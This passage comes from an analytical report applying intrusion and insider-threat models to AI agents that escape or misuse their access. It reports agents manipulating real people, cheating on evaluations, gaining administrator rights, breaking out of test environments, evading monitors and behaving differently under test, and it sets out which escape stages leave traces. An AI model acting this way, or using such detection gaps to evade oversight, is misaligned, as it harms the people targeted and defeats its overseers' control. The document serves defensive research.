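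Even that evidence could become overwhelming. Thousands of agents in an AI laboratory may read and edit the same code, which would soon create a path from almost every run to almost every other. HOLMES dealt with this by discarding paths that would require the attacker to break into too many separate programs. That is riskier with AI agents because, unlike a text viewer, an agent that opens a hijacked server's log may follow an instruction it finds there, without the attacker needing a second break-in.

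Developers have an advantage over the victims of SolarWinds because most of these records would belong to a single company. They would have to keep the alerts and the links between them for months, somewhere the agents cannot delete them, and record which person asked for each run. FireEye's investigation started when somebody asked an employee about a phone, and an AI company would need the record of who requested a run to ask the equivalent question.

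## Models for a threat that already has legitimate access

A company that deploys an AI agent gives it a login, tools and permission to use them. Hutchins and colleagues designed the kill chain for attackers who must first gain access, so only part of it applies to an agent that misuses access it already has.

### What remains of the seven stages

| Stage | What becomes of it for a deployed agent |
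|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Changes: the agent explores from inside, often as part of its work |
| Weaponization | Mostly falls away: the agent needs no disguised file, though it may write its own scripts |
| Delivery | Falls away: the company installed the agent itself |
| Exploitation | Often falls away: the agent already has permission to run commands |
| Installation | Changes: saved notes or scheduled jobs can carry work from one run to the next |
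| Command and control | Changes: no outsider gives orders, and instructions arrive through the company's own channels |
| Actions on objectives | Remains |

The delivery stage applies again if an outsider hijacks the agent, as in NVIDIA's example of the forum post with hidden instructions, but that case again involves a human attacker. The exploitation stage applies again if the agent tries to access something its permissions do not cover, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

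Bollinger and colleagues point out that if an agent's permissions cover everything it needs, there is no malicious code to flag and no breach to set off an alarm. The agent still has to explore its environment, but coding agents explore file systems as part of their normal work. A cybersecurity director they interviewed expected such an agent to use only approved tools, which would make its traffic look like an engineer's.

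The defender therefore has fewer chances to notice the agent than to notice an outsider, and each chance is probably worse, because the remaining stages look much like legitimate work.

### How people with access go wrong

Employers have had this problem with their own staff for much longer. In *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, a talk based on his time as the bureau's head of information security, Reidy defines insiders as "authorized people using their trusted access to do unauthorized things". An attacker with a stolen password does not count, so the intruder who used a partner's login at Lockheed Martin was still an outsider. A deployed agent that oversteps its task fits the definition, except that it is not a person.

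Reidy's insider kill chain has four stages. It begins with recruitment or a tipping point, when an employee goes from "good" to "bad". The employee then searches for the data, collects it, and gets it out by printing, disk, USB drive, network transfer or email. The search takes less time the better they know the organisation. Warning signs include vague searches, asking colleagues to find things, renaming files, and spreading downloads over several sessions. In the 65 espionage cases Reidy drew on, only about 5% of the spies had bad intentions when they joined, so screening new hires would have missed nearly all of them.

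Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), try to explain how an employee reaches that tipping point. Their critical path has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviour, and a poor response by the organisation. One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army soldier who gave WikiLeaks a huge amount of classified material in 2010. Manning had long-standing links to hackers (a predisposition) and had experienced family upheaval and job losses (stressors). The concerning behaviour included posting a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube. The Army responded poorly after a violent episode and a demotion, taking away Manning's weapon but leaving the computer access in place.

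MITRE's catalogue of insider techniques leaves out this personal history. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense built the catalogue from the case files of organisations in fields such as health care, finance and technology, and deliberately excluded motive. The catalogue had grown to 47 techniques by 2024 (Sundar, 2024). Most cases involved data theft or fraud, according to the center's *Case Analysis*. Thieves often downloaded more than 500 files from shared storage and gathered them in one place before taking them out, commonly on a USB drive. Fraudsters used permissions they already had to create accounts or issue refunds. Privilege escalation was rare or absent, whereas OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights.

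Every technique in the insider catalogue also appears in ATT&CK, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats*. On a computer, insiders apparently use only techniques that outside attackers also use. Their misuse is difficult to identify because their jobs often require the same actions.

### How well the signs pick out offenders

The FBI compared a test group, made up of the 65 espionage cases and more than 200 "non-model employees", with everyone else who used its systems. The two groups showed no meaningful difference in the average amount of data leaving through five exit routes. Averages were a poor guide because under 2% of staff moved over 80% of the data. Reidy's team did better by comparing each person with their own past behaviour. Over 90 days, 21% of the test group had more than one unusual spike in the data they moved, compared with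 12% of the others.

That difference is real but not very useful. If the same rates held at an agency with 10,000 staff and ten spies, the test would flag two of the spies and about 1,200 innocent people.

The FBI had also tried to predict which employees would turn against it, with worse results. Schneier (2013), in *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program*, quotes a description of the system as "statistically worse than random". Reidy preferred deterrence to prediction. Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013) reports that he considered personnel records of who was facing discipline or dismissal much more valuable than software that tracks digital habits.

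The critical path relies heavily on such records, but the evidence for it mostly describes offenders. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before giving secrets to a foreign government. They give no comparable figure for loyal employees, many of whom have also had poor reviews. They do say that very few employees show every factor on the path, and they acknowledge that the power to predict who will offend is "not well established".

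Shaw has since reported a more promising sign in *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*: unusual levels of anger, blame and a sense of victimhood in people's messages distinguish those with other indicators of insider risk from those who are merely unhappy. This does not yet show that the sign can distinguish offenders.

MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes an experiment in which 150 employees searched for sensitive information on a live company network, collected it and sent it out. One group did so as if for a government customer. A second had to send it to a competitor without getting caught, and a third had the same instructions as the second but also had expertise in hacking and defence. Because the task was otherwise the same, differences between the honest group and the others should mostly reflect intent.

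The malicious participants searched and collected differently, but neither general anomaly detection nor frameworks designed for outside attackers helped. Exfiltration often showed up in the logs, but it was hard to tell from legitimate transfers, and many of the methods broke no rule. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) therefore advises looking for risky behaviour before the data leaves. Although a data thief can hardly avoid exfiltration, that stage is of little use for detection if defenders cannot recognise it.

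MITRE also tested whether the order of events helps identify insiders. It generated 5,957,005 sequences from activities it had already linked to insider risk, and only 13 looked potentially useful. With so many candidates, some of those 13 may be due to chance. MITRE recommends looking for risky actions that occur together, in any order. This counts against applying a strict kill chain to insiders, and against RapSheet's use of the usual order of tactics as evidence. But the participants were acting on instructions and risked nothing, so real thieves may behave differently.

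An older system came closer to a usable alarm by checking whether employees' activity fit their jobs. Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *ELICIT*, combined records of what employees read, searched for and printed with their job descriptions, projects and contacts. Colleagues acted out scenarios based on real cases, such as an employee gathering material on aviation that had nothing to do with their duties. ELICIT flagged these insiders on 16 of the 19 days they were active. It flagged an average of 23 of the 1,548 users it scored each day, so even on a day when it caught an insider, an analyst would have had to check about 20 innocent people as well.

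### Which signs an AI agent could show

| Warning sign in an employee | Counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Grievance, money trouble, heavy drinking, bereavement | None |
| Working at odd hours | None, since agents run at any hour |
| Earlier rule-breaking | Partial: records of earlier runs and tests of the same model |
| A tipping point | Partial: a new version, new instructions or a hijacking |
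| Unusual access | Direct |
| Collecting data beyond the job | Direct |
| Managers who ignore warnings | Direct |

The missing signs include those Reidy valued most. A model can produce resentful text, but the research on disgruntlement compares employees with their peers, and there is no reason to expect its results to apply to models. Losing odd hours as a sign matters less, because MITRE advises against using them even for people except in extreme cases.

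The closest equivalent to a stressor may be an event in the model's development. In Bollinger and colleagues' hypothetical case of a power-seeking agent, the trouble starts after an update to its reward function (the measure of success used in training), when an upcoming evaluation could lead to its modification or shutdown. Developers schedule such events, so they would know when to watch more closely, whereas an employer seldom knows in advance when an employee will face a stressor.

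Collecting data beyond the task is probably the best warning sign to borrow from insider-threat detection. ELICIT had to infer people's duties from their job titles and colleagues, but an agent's task is usually written down. A developer can also give the same task to many copies of the agent and see which files they normally open. This makes it easy to notice when an agent assigned to fix a bug reads the payroll files.

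But many tasks are vague. An agent told to "find out why costs are rising" may have a good reason to open the payroll files. Comparing copies of an agent has a weakness too, because if they all collect too much, that will look normal.

### The Diamond Model without an intruder

The Diamond Model, which Caltagirone and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes an attack by its parts instead of its stages. An adversary uses a capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. In the emails that Lockheed Martin caught in March 2009, the capability was the exploit and backdoor, the infrastructure included the server waiting for a connection, and the intended victims were the recipients. The adversary was unknown, but the model allows for missing parts, and analysts use the parts they know to look for the rest.

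Bollinger and colleagues chose this model for AI because it focuses on what an analyst can observe, and an AI's intentions may be impossible to establish. The model's four parts still make sense for an agent that escapes its developer. The agent needs computing power, and its first victim is the developer. It has no associates to trace, but it does have a lineage, since somebody trained, adapted and deployed it.

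The other profile describes an agent that never leaves. In the hypothetical case, a defence ministry buys an AI system to manage military supplies and gives it access to inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. The system pursues efficiency targets, reroutes supplies based on its own assessment of threats, and gives explanations that satisfy whoever asks. Over six months the ministry comes to depend on it, and discovers only during fighting that forward positions are short of supplies.

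The model loses most of its meaning here because all four parts are inside the ministry. The "adversary" is a system the ministry bought, its capability is the access the ministry granted, and it runs on systems the ministry provided. The ministry is both its operator and its main victim. Bollinger and colleagues find that there is no intrusion to analyse and that there may never be a clear incident to investigate. Everyone knows which system made the decisions, so there is no attacker to identify. The remaining question is whether the system's behaviour still serves the institution's interests, which they call "a judgement call, not a technical finding".

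Somebody can make that judgement only if the ministry has recorded the system's purpose separately from its targets. An officer would have learned more from counting the stock at a forward position than from the efficiency figures in this story, which might have improved every month. The system's own explanations are poor evidence. In a 2023 test by Apollo Research, for example, an AI trading model under pressure to perform made illegal trades on inside information and invented a justification when questioned.

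Bollinger and colleagues consider this the more urgent of their two threats because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. They cite the coding agent that took down an Amazon service for 13 hours as a small-scale example. The outage shows that an agent can do damage with access it was given, but it is weak evidence for months of unnoticed drift because it was sudden and people noticed it.

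### When people stop checking

Such drift becomes more likely if the people in charge stop checking the agent's work. Several practitioners interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that as agents prove useful, operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A software engineer predicted cases where AI "just did things" and people let it "because they got lazy". The interviews did not measure how fast checking declines or how common the problem is.

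Even a modest decline in a reviewer's chance of catching each step could let many more harmful projects through. Suppose a project takes seven steps, and the reviewer has an independent 30% chance of catching each one. The project gets through 8.2% of the time. If the reviewer's chance falls to 5% per step, it gets through 70% of the time. A monitor that watches only the agent would record no change, because the agent is behaving exactly as before.

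Some of the evidence is therefore in the reviewers' behaviour. A company could record how long reviewers spend on each approval and how often they reject or change something. Those figures are ambiguous, because a reviewer who has seen months of good work has some reason to speed up. A better test would be to have someone other than the reviewers slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

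The critical path's account of organisational failures applies to AI almost unchanged. Shaw and Sellers list inattention and inadequate investigation among the failures that let an employee continue towards a hostile act, and a company can make the same mistakes with an AI agent.

### When nobody intends the outcome

Harm can also build up without any system breaking a rule or seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described one version of this, gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over society erodes as AI takes over work and decisions that used to require people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that the incentives acting on the economy, culture and states could make each drift away from human preferences. People might end up unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

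A staged model can still describe part of this process inside a single institution. The ministry might begin by taking the system's advice, then approve its decisions, then check only a sample, and finally become unable to operate without it. The last stage matters most, because the ministry can take back control as long as its staff can still do the work. If it regularly switches the system off for a day and checks whether supplies arrive, it should discover the problem while it still has people who remember the job. However, these stages describe the ministry's dependence, and they would be the same whether the system was hostile, badly designed or excellent.

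The approach largely fails when applied to a whole society. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to make an attacker's next attempt require more resources, but a society-wide shift to AI has no attacker. Each company that hands work to AI may be making a sensible choice, and if one holds back, its competitors can still go ahead. Employment figures or company accounts might provide plenty of evidence of the change, but a detection point also requires someone who can intervene. A government is the obvious candidate, but states are among the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drift.

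Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, so monitoring should track what people can still do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach from safety engineering that requires neither an attacker nor a sequence of stages. An analyst maps who or what controls a process, how that controller acts on the process and how it gets feedback on the results, and asks how each part, or the connections between them, could lead to harm. This can reveal dangers even when every component works as intended. In the ministry's case, the analysis would show that officials were supervising the system largely through its own explanations, a weakness they could have found before it made any decisions.

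Barrett and colleagues have worked out the method only for simple arrangements with one controller. They leave systems without a single controller, such as most economies, to later work.

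## Staged models of AI systems escaping control

An AI system that escapes its developer has to find computers to run on and a way to pay for them, and it has to keep running once people start looking for it. Several groups have therefore described an escape as a series of stages.

### From one agent to many copies

METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model mostly concerns what happens after an escape. In this scenario, uncontrolled agents earn or steal money, spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves, and hide from people who try to shut them down. Each round of copies can pay for the next, so the number of copies may grow. The first agent does not have to break out by itself, since a thief could steal its weights or a developer could publish them.

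Bollinger and colleagues start their scenario earlier, inside the laboratory, where a hypothetical power-seeking agent copies itself to outside servers. The agent later earns cryptocurrency by reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for them, and uses it to pay for more computing power. Harm is a side effect of gathering resources, which the agent does because they help with whatever goal it has. Each addition makes it better at gathering more. The paper also describes a shorter path, in which an agent rents access to a model from commercial AI providers, possibly under a pseudonym, without copying any weights.

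RepliBench comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release. It splits self-replication into the abilities a model would need, such as obtaining computing power without help, and tests them in controlled environments. In results from the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in simplified settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Models still struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources, and AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

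A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks can be much less likely to complete them all in sequence. If replication took five steps and the model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time, or more often if it could retry failed steps. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues judged that agents still could not replicate entirely by themselves with publicly available techniques. They read two 2025 benchmarks as showing that models could already start machines at cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights past simple security. The benchmark scores are now more than a year old and probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

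METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, examines whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments inside those companies, which the agents may never leave. *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that training may give agents a motive, because it rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. An agent with a very hard task could benefit from more computing power, even without approval. METR observed that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that agents could secretly start small rogue deployments, but that these would probably collapse once people investigated properly.

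The developers' own documents are less sequential. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of its Claude Opus 4 models, which METR examined in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), looked for "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". That wording covers early preparation as well as the final harm. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists abilities that could make loss of control possible, including doing AI research independently, recognising tests and monitors, and behaving differently when a monitor is present. The list helps a developer decide which models need closer watching, but it does not describe the order of steps an escaping model would take.

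METR describes escaped agents whose weights have already been copied, whereas Bollinger and colleagues treat copying the weights as the turning point. An agent inside an AI company may never need to copy its weights. Together, the accounts contain six stages: gaining access, obtaining computing power, obtaining money, making copies, persisting, and influencing people. The order can vary. An agent that steals computing power may need money late or not at all, and one that is good at persuading people may start by influencing them and get everything else from them.

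### Severity scales

Some well-known models of loss of control rank outcomes by how bad they are, although they look like sequences. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, uses three bands. As Bollinger and colleagues summarise them, "deviation" covers harm that falls short of national-level consequences. In "bounded loss of control", the damage is severe and hard to contain but still manageable. In "strict loss of control", the worst band, the damage is as severe as possible and irreversible. Chin and colleagues explain that the bands are based on severity and persistence.

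The 13-hour outage that a coding agent caused at Amazon would count as deviation. If the military supply system in Bollinger and colleagues' other scenario left troops short of supplies during a war, that would probably be bounded loss of control. But neither event has to follow from the other, because a system can cause severe damage without earlier small incidents, and even thousands of small incidents may lead to nothing worse.

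The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses warning levels from 0 to 5. These look more like stages because a level can rise as a situation gets worse, but a move from level 2 to level 3 indicates only that the danger has increased, not what the AI system did or still has to do. An official could use the levels to decide how many people to alert, but would need a staged model to tell them where to look.

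The think tank also proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goals that generalise wrongly from training, and drift in a model or its behaviour. Only unauthorised resource acquisition closely matches a stage. Deception, for example, could occur at any point in an escape and very often occurs without one.

### Putting the six stages to four tests

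A stage should meet four conditions to give useful warning: the AI system cannot avoid it, it leaves a trace, someone with the power to act can see that trace, and innocent activity seldom looks the same. None of the six stages meets all four conditions in every case.

An AI agent often does not need to gain access because the developer or customer has already granted it. If the agent does need more, the best evidence is in the organisation's own logs. Outsiders can look for passwords and access keys leaked in public code, or for weak security at a supplier. These show that a break-in is possible, but not that an AI system has carried one out, and human programmers often leak keys by accident.

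An agent needs computing power, although it may already have enough. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and 72 or more if it uses a "mixture of experts", a design that divides the model into many parts and uses a few of them at a time. Few companies can supply this, so an agent that relies on a frontier model must send its requests to one of them. The director called monitoring traffic to these providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

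That claim is reasonable as a guide to where to look, but less informative about what an analyst would find there. The same paper concedes that ordinary developers contact these providers so often that traffic volume is not a reliable sign, and that an agent stands out only if the scale or timing of its activity is unusual. A network operator can see that a machine contacted an AI provider, but the provider may also see what the machine asked for, which gives it a much better chance of recognising trouble.

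An escaped agent would need little money to run. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate five million tokens (the pieces of words that models produce) a day, at a cost of about $75, or roughly $27,000 a year. That amount would go unnoticed in the accounts of any large company, and an agent using stolen computing power would not have to pay it. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, but an interviewee who specialised in geospatial intelligence warned that analysts may overestimate how much these transactions reveal about a particular agent.

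If the developer keeps the weights secret, copying is a better stage to monitor. Sending five terabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second, for example, would take about 11 hours, and very few people or programs have a good reason to send the complete weights outside the company, so the developer is well placed to notice. If the weights are public, this evidence is useless because one more download would not stand out. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of open models modified to remove safety training, which users had downloaded 43.1 million times.

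Persistence matters only if the harm takes time. A persistent agent may work around the clock, but most automated software does too. A machine learning engineer suggested looking for habits, such as a preference for certain domain names or cloud providers, or stray emojis in a system's routine checks. Another suggestion was that a rogue agent might repair the flaw it had used to get into a machine, to keep other intruders out. Criminal hackers have done this too, so a repaired flaw would be evidence of an intruder but not necessarily of an AI.

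Influence could replace almost any other stage, since an AI system could persuade a person to open an account, approve a purchase or copy a file for it. Influence leaves evidence in conversations and in the institution's decisions, but that evidence is hard to interpret because an assistant that gives persuasive reasons for a purchase may be right.

Bollinger and colleagues identify 12 traces that an outside observer might use and rate how feasible each is to detect. The following table uses their ratings, but the division into stages and the judgements about necessity are not theirs.

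| Stage | Can the agent avoid it? | Traces and feasibility | Who sees them | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Yes, if it already has broad permissions | Activity in public code, including leaked keys (high); suppliers' security weaknesses (medium) | Anyone who looks, though internal logs show more | Very common |
| Computing power | It can avoid acquiring more, but not using some | Traffic to AI providers (medium) | Network operators and the providers | Very common |
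| Money | Yes, if it steals computing power or already has it | None of the 12 | Payment companies and cloud billing staff | Very common |
| Copies | Not if it must run a secret model beyond the developer's reach | Unexpected connections or replication (low, but high with regulatory access) | The developer, then whoever hosts the copy | Rare for complete weights, common for other data |
| Persistence | Yes, if it can act quickly | Habits in setting up infrastructure (medium); non-stop activity (medium) | Hosting companies and some outside analysts | Very common |
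| Influence | Often | Transcripts from users (high); plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing (medium); purchasing, budget and regulatory records (high) | Users, auditors and the public | Common |
| Any stage | Does not apply | Far more work than the task requires, or great skill applied to a trivial goal (high); incident databases (high); odd chains of decisions (medium) | Operators, users and people who report incidents | Common |

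A "high" rating means that an analyst could realistically collect and use the evidence, not that it would prove an escape. Anyone can read a public incident database, for example, but it contains only events that someone noticed, understood and reported. Bollinger and colleagues rate the value of each trace separately and give non-stop activity a low value because it is easy to imitate.

The ratings are based on published literature and 14 interviews, not on measurements from confirmed cases of loss of control. Only four of the interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure. The project took 12 weeks, and its authors call their frameworks exploratory. Some interviewees were sceptical about the whole approach. A security engineer said of years spent trying to detect unusual behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". A software engineer thought it would be "futile" to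 try to tell agents from people by their technical traces, and recommended monitoring both in the same way.

It is difficult to copy a secret model without transferring its complete weights, and such a transfer is hard to mistake for routine work. Yet of all the traces in the table, it is the one outsiders are least able to detect. Most of the traces with high ratings come from ordinary public activity, which makes them easy to collect but also ambiguous.

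### Signs in ordinary use

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users have posted online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 of these transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They identified 698 credible incidents. In one, a model kept up a deception for months. In another, an agent published a hostile article about a software developer who had rejected its code. In a third, a model got round a restriction by deceiving another AI model.

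Dividing 698 by 183,420 does not show that AI systems scheme in 0.4% of conversations. People are much more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, which raises the figure. They also cannot report a deception that worked on them, which lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The number of incidents per month rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If the growth in posts reflects growing public interest, that interest explains only part of the rise, and a roughly 2.9-fold increase remains. This could come from more scheming per conversation, but also from more people using agents, agents having more tools, or users getting better at spotting bad behaviour. The study is good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but weaker evidence that any given model has become more likely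 to scheme.

It also provides little information about most of the six stages. Bollinger and colleagues note that these incidents are odd outputs in conversations and interaction logs, not evidence of AI systems operating on their own in the real world. They are mainly relevant to influence and a willingness to break rules, and they don't show whether agents are collecting computing power.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a stricter standard, listing only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. It listed 44 cases, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This is reassuring only about the incidents people have found, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely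 to appear in the list.

### The 122 test runs

On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. It had been giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. It did not think any of them had caused real harm.

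One agent used false identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them to run the files. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and material it had left behind. Other agents found and used them. These actions belong to the stages of gaining access, influence and persistence. The last case is the most interesting for a staged model because one run's preparation made another run's work easier.

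The overall rate of 8% is a poor guide to any particular model because the rates differed so much between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. That leaves one among the other 79, or about 1%. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Neither rate measures how often these models would do the same for an ordinary customer, because the test conditions made bad behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block malicious hacking. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, and the challenge was close to impossible, which may have pushed them towards more unusual methods. The test is still useful because it shows what the models could and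 would do under these conditions, and a thief or a careless customer could create similar ones.

The agents may also have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar but less prominent results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

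The incident also shows that a trace does not always give early warning. The unusual transfers led AISI to the problem, but its monitoring was not designed to watch runs in progress. In another test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. That attempt set off a security alert at AISI, and no information leaked. The two cases differed more in whether a working alarm was in place than in how the models behaved.

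### Could a more capable system skip the stages?

The agents in all of these examples left plenty of evidence. A more capable system might need fewer steps, or might recognise a monitor and wait until it was gone. If so, staged models would work best against clumsy systems and give defenders false confidence about the ones that matter most. This objection is serious, and recent evidence strengthens it.

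Monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

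*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI's findings from 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing can also plan more without leaving a written trace. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified subjects out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without an instruction.

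AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected setup, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its test runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

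The monitor in this experiment caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, which supports staged models. Longer escapes gave it more chances to detect them. A defender can therefore still gain something by making escape more complicated, even against a model that often escapes a simple sandbox. AISI considers monitoring useful for now but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

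Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they connected signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a substantive choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Suspecting a test might have made the model more careful, or more reckless because nothing seemed real, as may have happened in the AISI incident.

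A model's tendency to behave well when it detects monitoring undermines tests more than it undermines monitoring in use. A good test result is then weak evidence of how the model will behave unobserved. But a company that monitors all of the model's real work benefits from this tendency, because the model has no unobserved work in which to misbehave. If the monitoring has gaps and the model can tell where they are, it can misbehave there, and the monitoring will look more effective than it is.

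### Are some needs impossible to avoid?

The usual reply to the objection is that a model always needs chips and electricity to run, however intelligent it is and even if it needs no money or accomplices. For frontier models, the necessary chips and power supply are concentrated in a small number of places. This need is real, but whether it produces a warning depends on what the AI system does next.

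It works best against a system that spreads. At Bollinger and colleagues' estimate of $75 a day each, 10,000 very active agents would cost $750,000 a day, or about $270 million a year. Even if the agents stole the computing power, its owners would have thousands of busy machines they could not account for. Growth of the kind METR described in 2024 would be difficult to hide from every cloud provider, though the providers might take a while to realise that seemingly separate customers were connected.

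The reply is much weaker against a single copy. A standard machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a model with five terabytes of weights would need eight such machines. Cloud providers routinely rent that much to ordinary customers. Future systems may need less. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent assigned to publish a phone app reorganised its own work halfway through and cut its running costs to a tenth, without anyone asking it to. The same agent invented a phone number instead of requesting a real one, and people found out only when they later read the logs.

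Outsiders would see almost no trace of smaller models running on home computers. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed dismissed such models as "really not that smart", and another interviewee doubted that the threat was near. These judgements depend on what a cheap computer could run in the first half of 2026, so they will go out of date sooner than the point that a model needs a computer to run on.

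The reply fails altogether if the agent stays where it is. An agent inside an AI company already runs on some of the best hardware in the world and can misuse it without acquiring more. The military supply system also had all the computing power it needed. In such cases, the developer or customer has to watch for changes in what the computers are doing, because the amount of computing may stay the same.

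An agent that rents access to a model is harder to classify. Bollinger and colleagues argue that as more of a model's ability comes from the computing it does while answering, stealing weights will matter less than what an agent does with ordinary paid access. This seems right about how much harm an agent could do, but it is less convincing about permanent loss of control, because the provider can close the agent's account once it identifies it. A model whose weights are secret needs a copy of them somewhere else to run beyond its developer's control, unless people have become unable or unwilling to shut it down.

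Transferring the weights is therefore the hardest stage to skip in a lasting escape, and the developer is best able to detect it. The developer has little time, however, because sending five terabytes takes 11 hours at one gigabit per second and just over an hour at ten.

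## The 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 took over parts of the production systems that Hugging Face uses to serve customers. They do not appear to have copied their own weights, so OpenAI could still shut them down. The incident is the best available test of whether staged intrusion models give early warning, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed timelines.

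METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an account from outside both companies. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several mistakes in the agents' analysis and expect that others remain. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July and excluded its own response, so the account of the earlier warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

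### The test and the timeline

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model receives a program with a known flaw and has to write a working attack on it. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages from outside for them. All the agents shared this service, and many used the same login. It was supposed to provide narrow, controlled access, but it gave the agents a possible route to the internet and a place to leave things for each other.

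The dates below come from OpenAI, whose timeline does not assign kill chain stages. Some of the matches are loose.

| Date | Event | Kill chain stage | Who could see it | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
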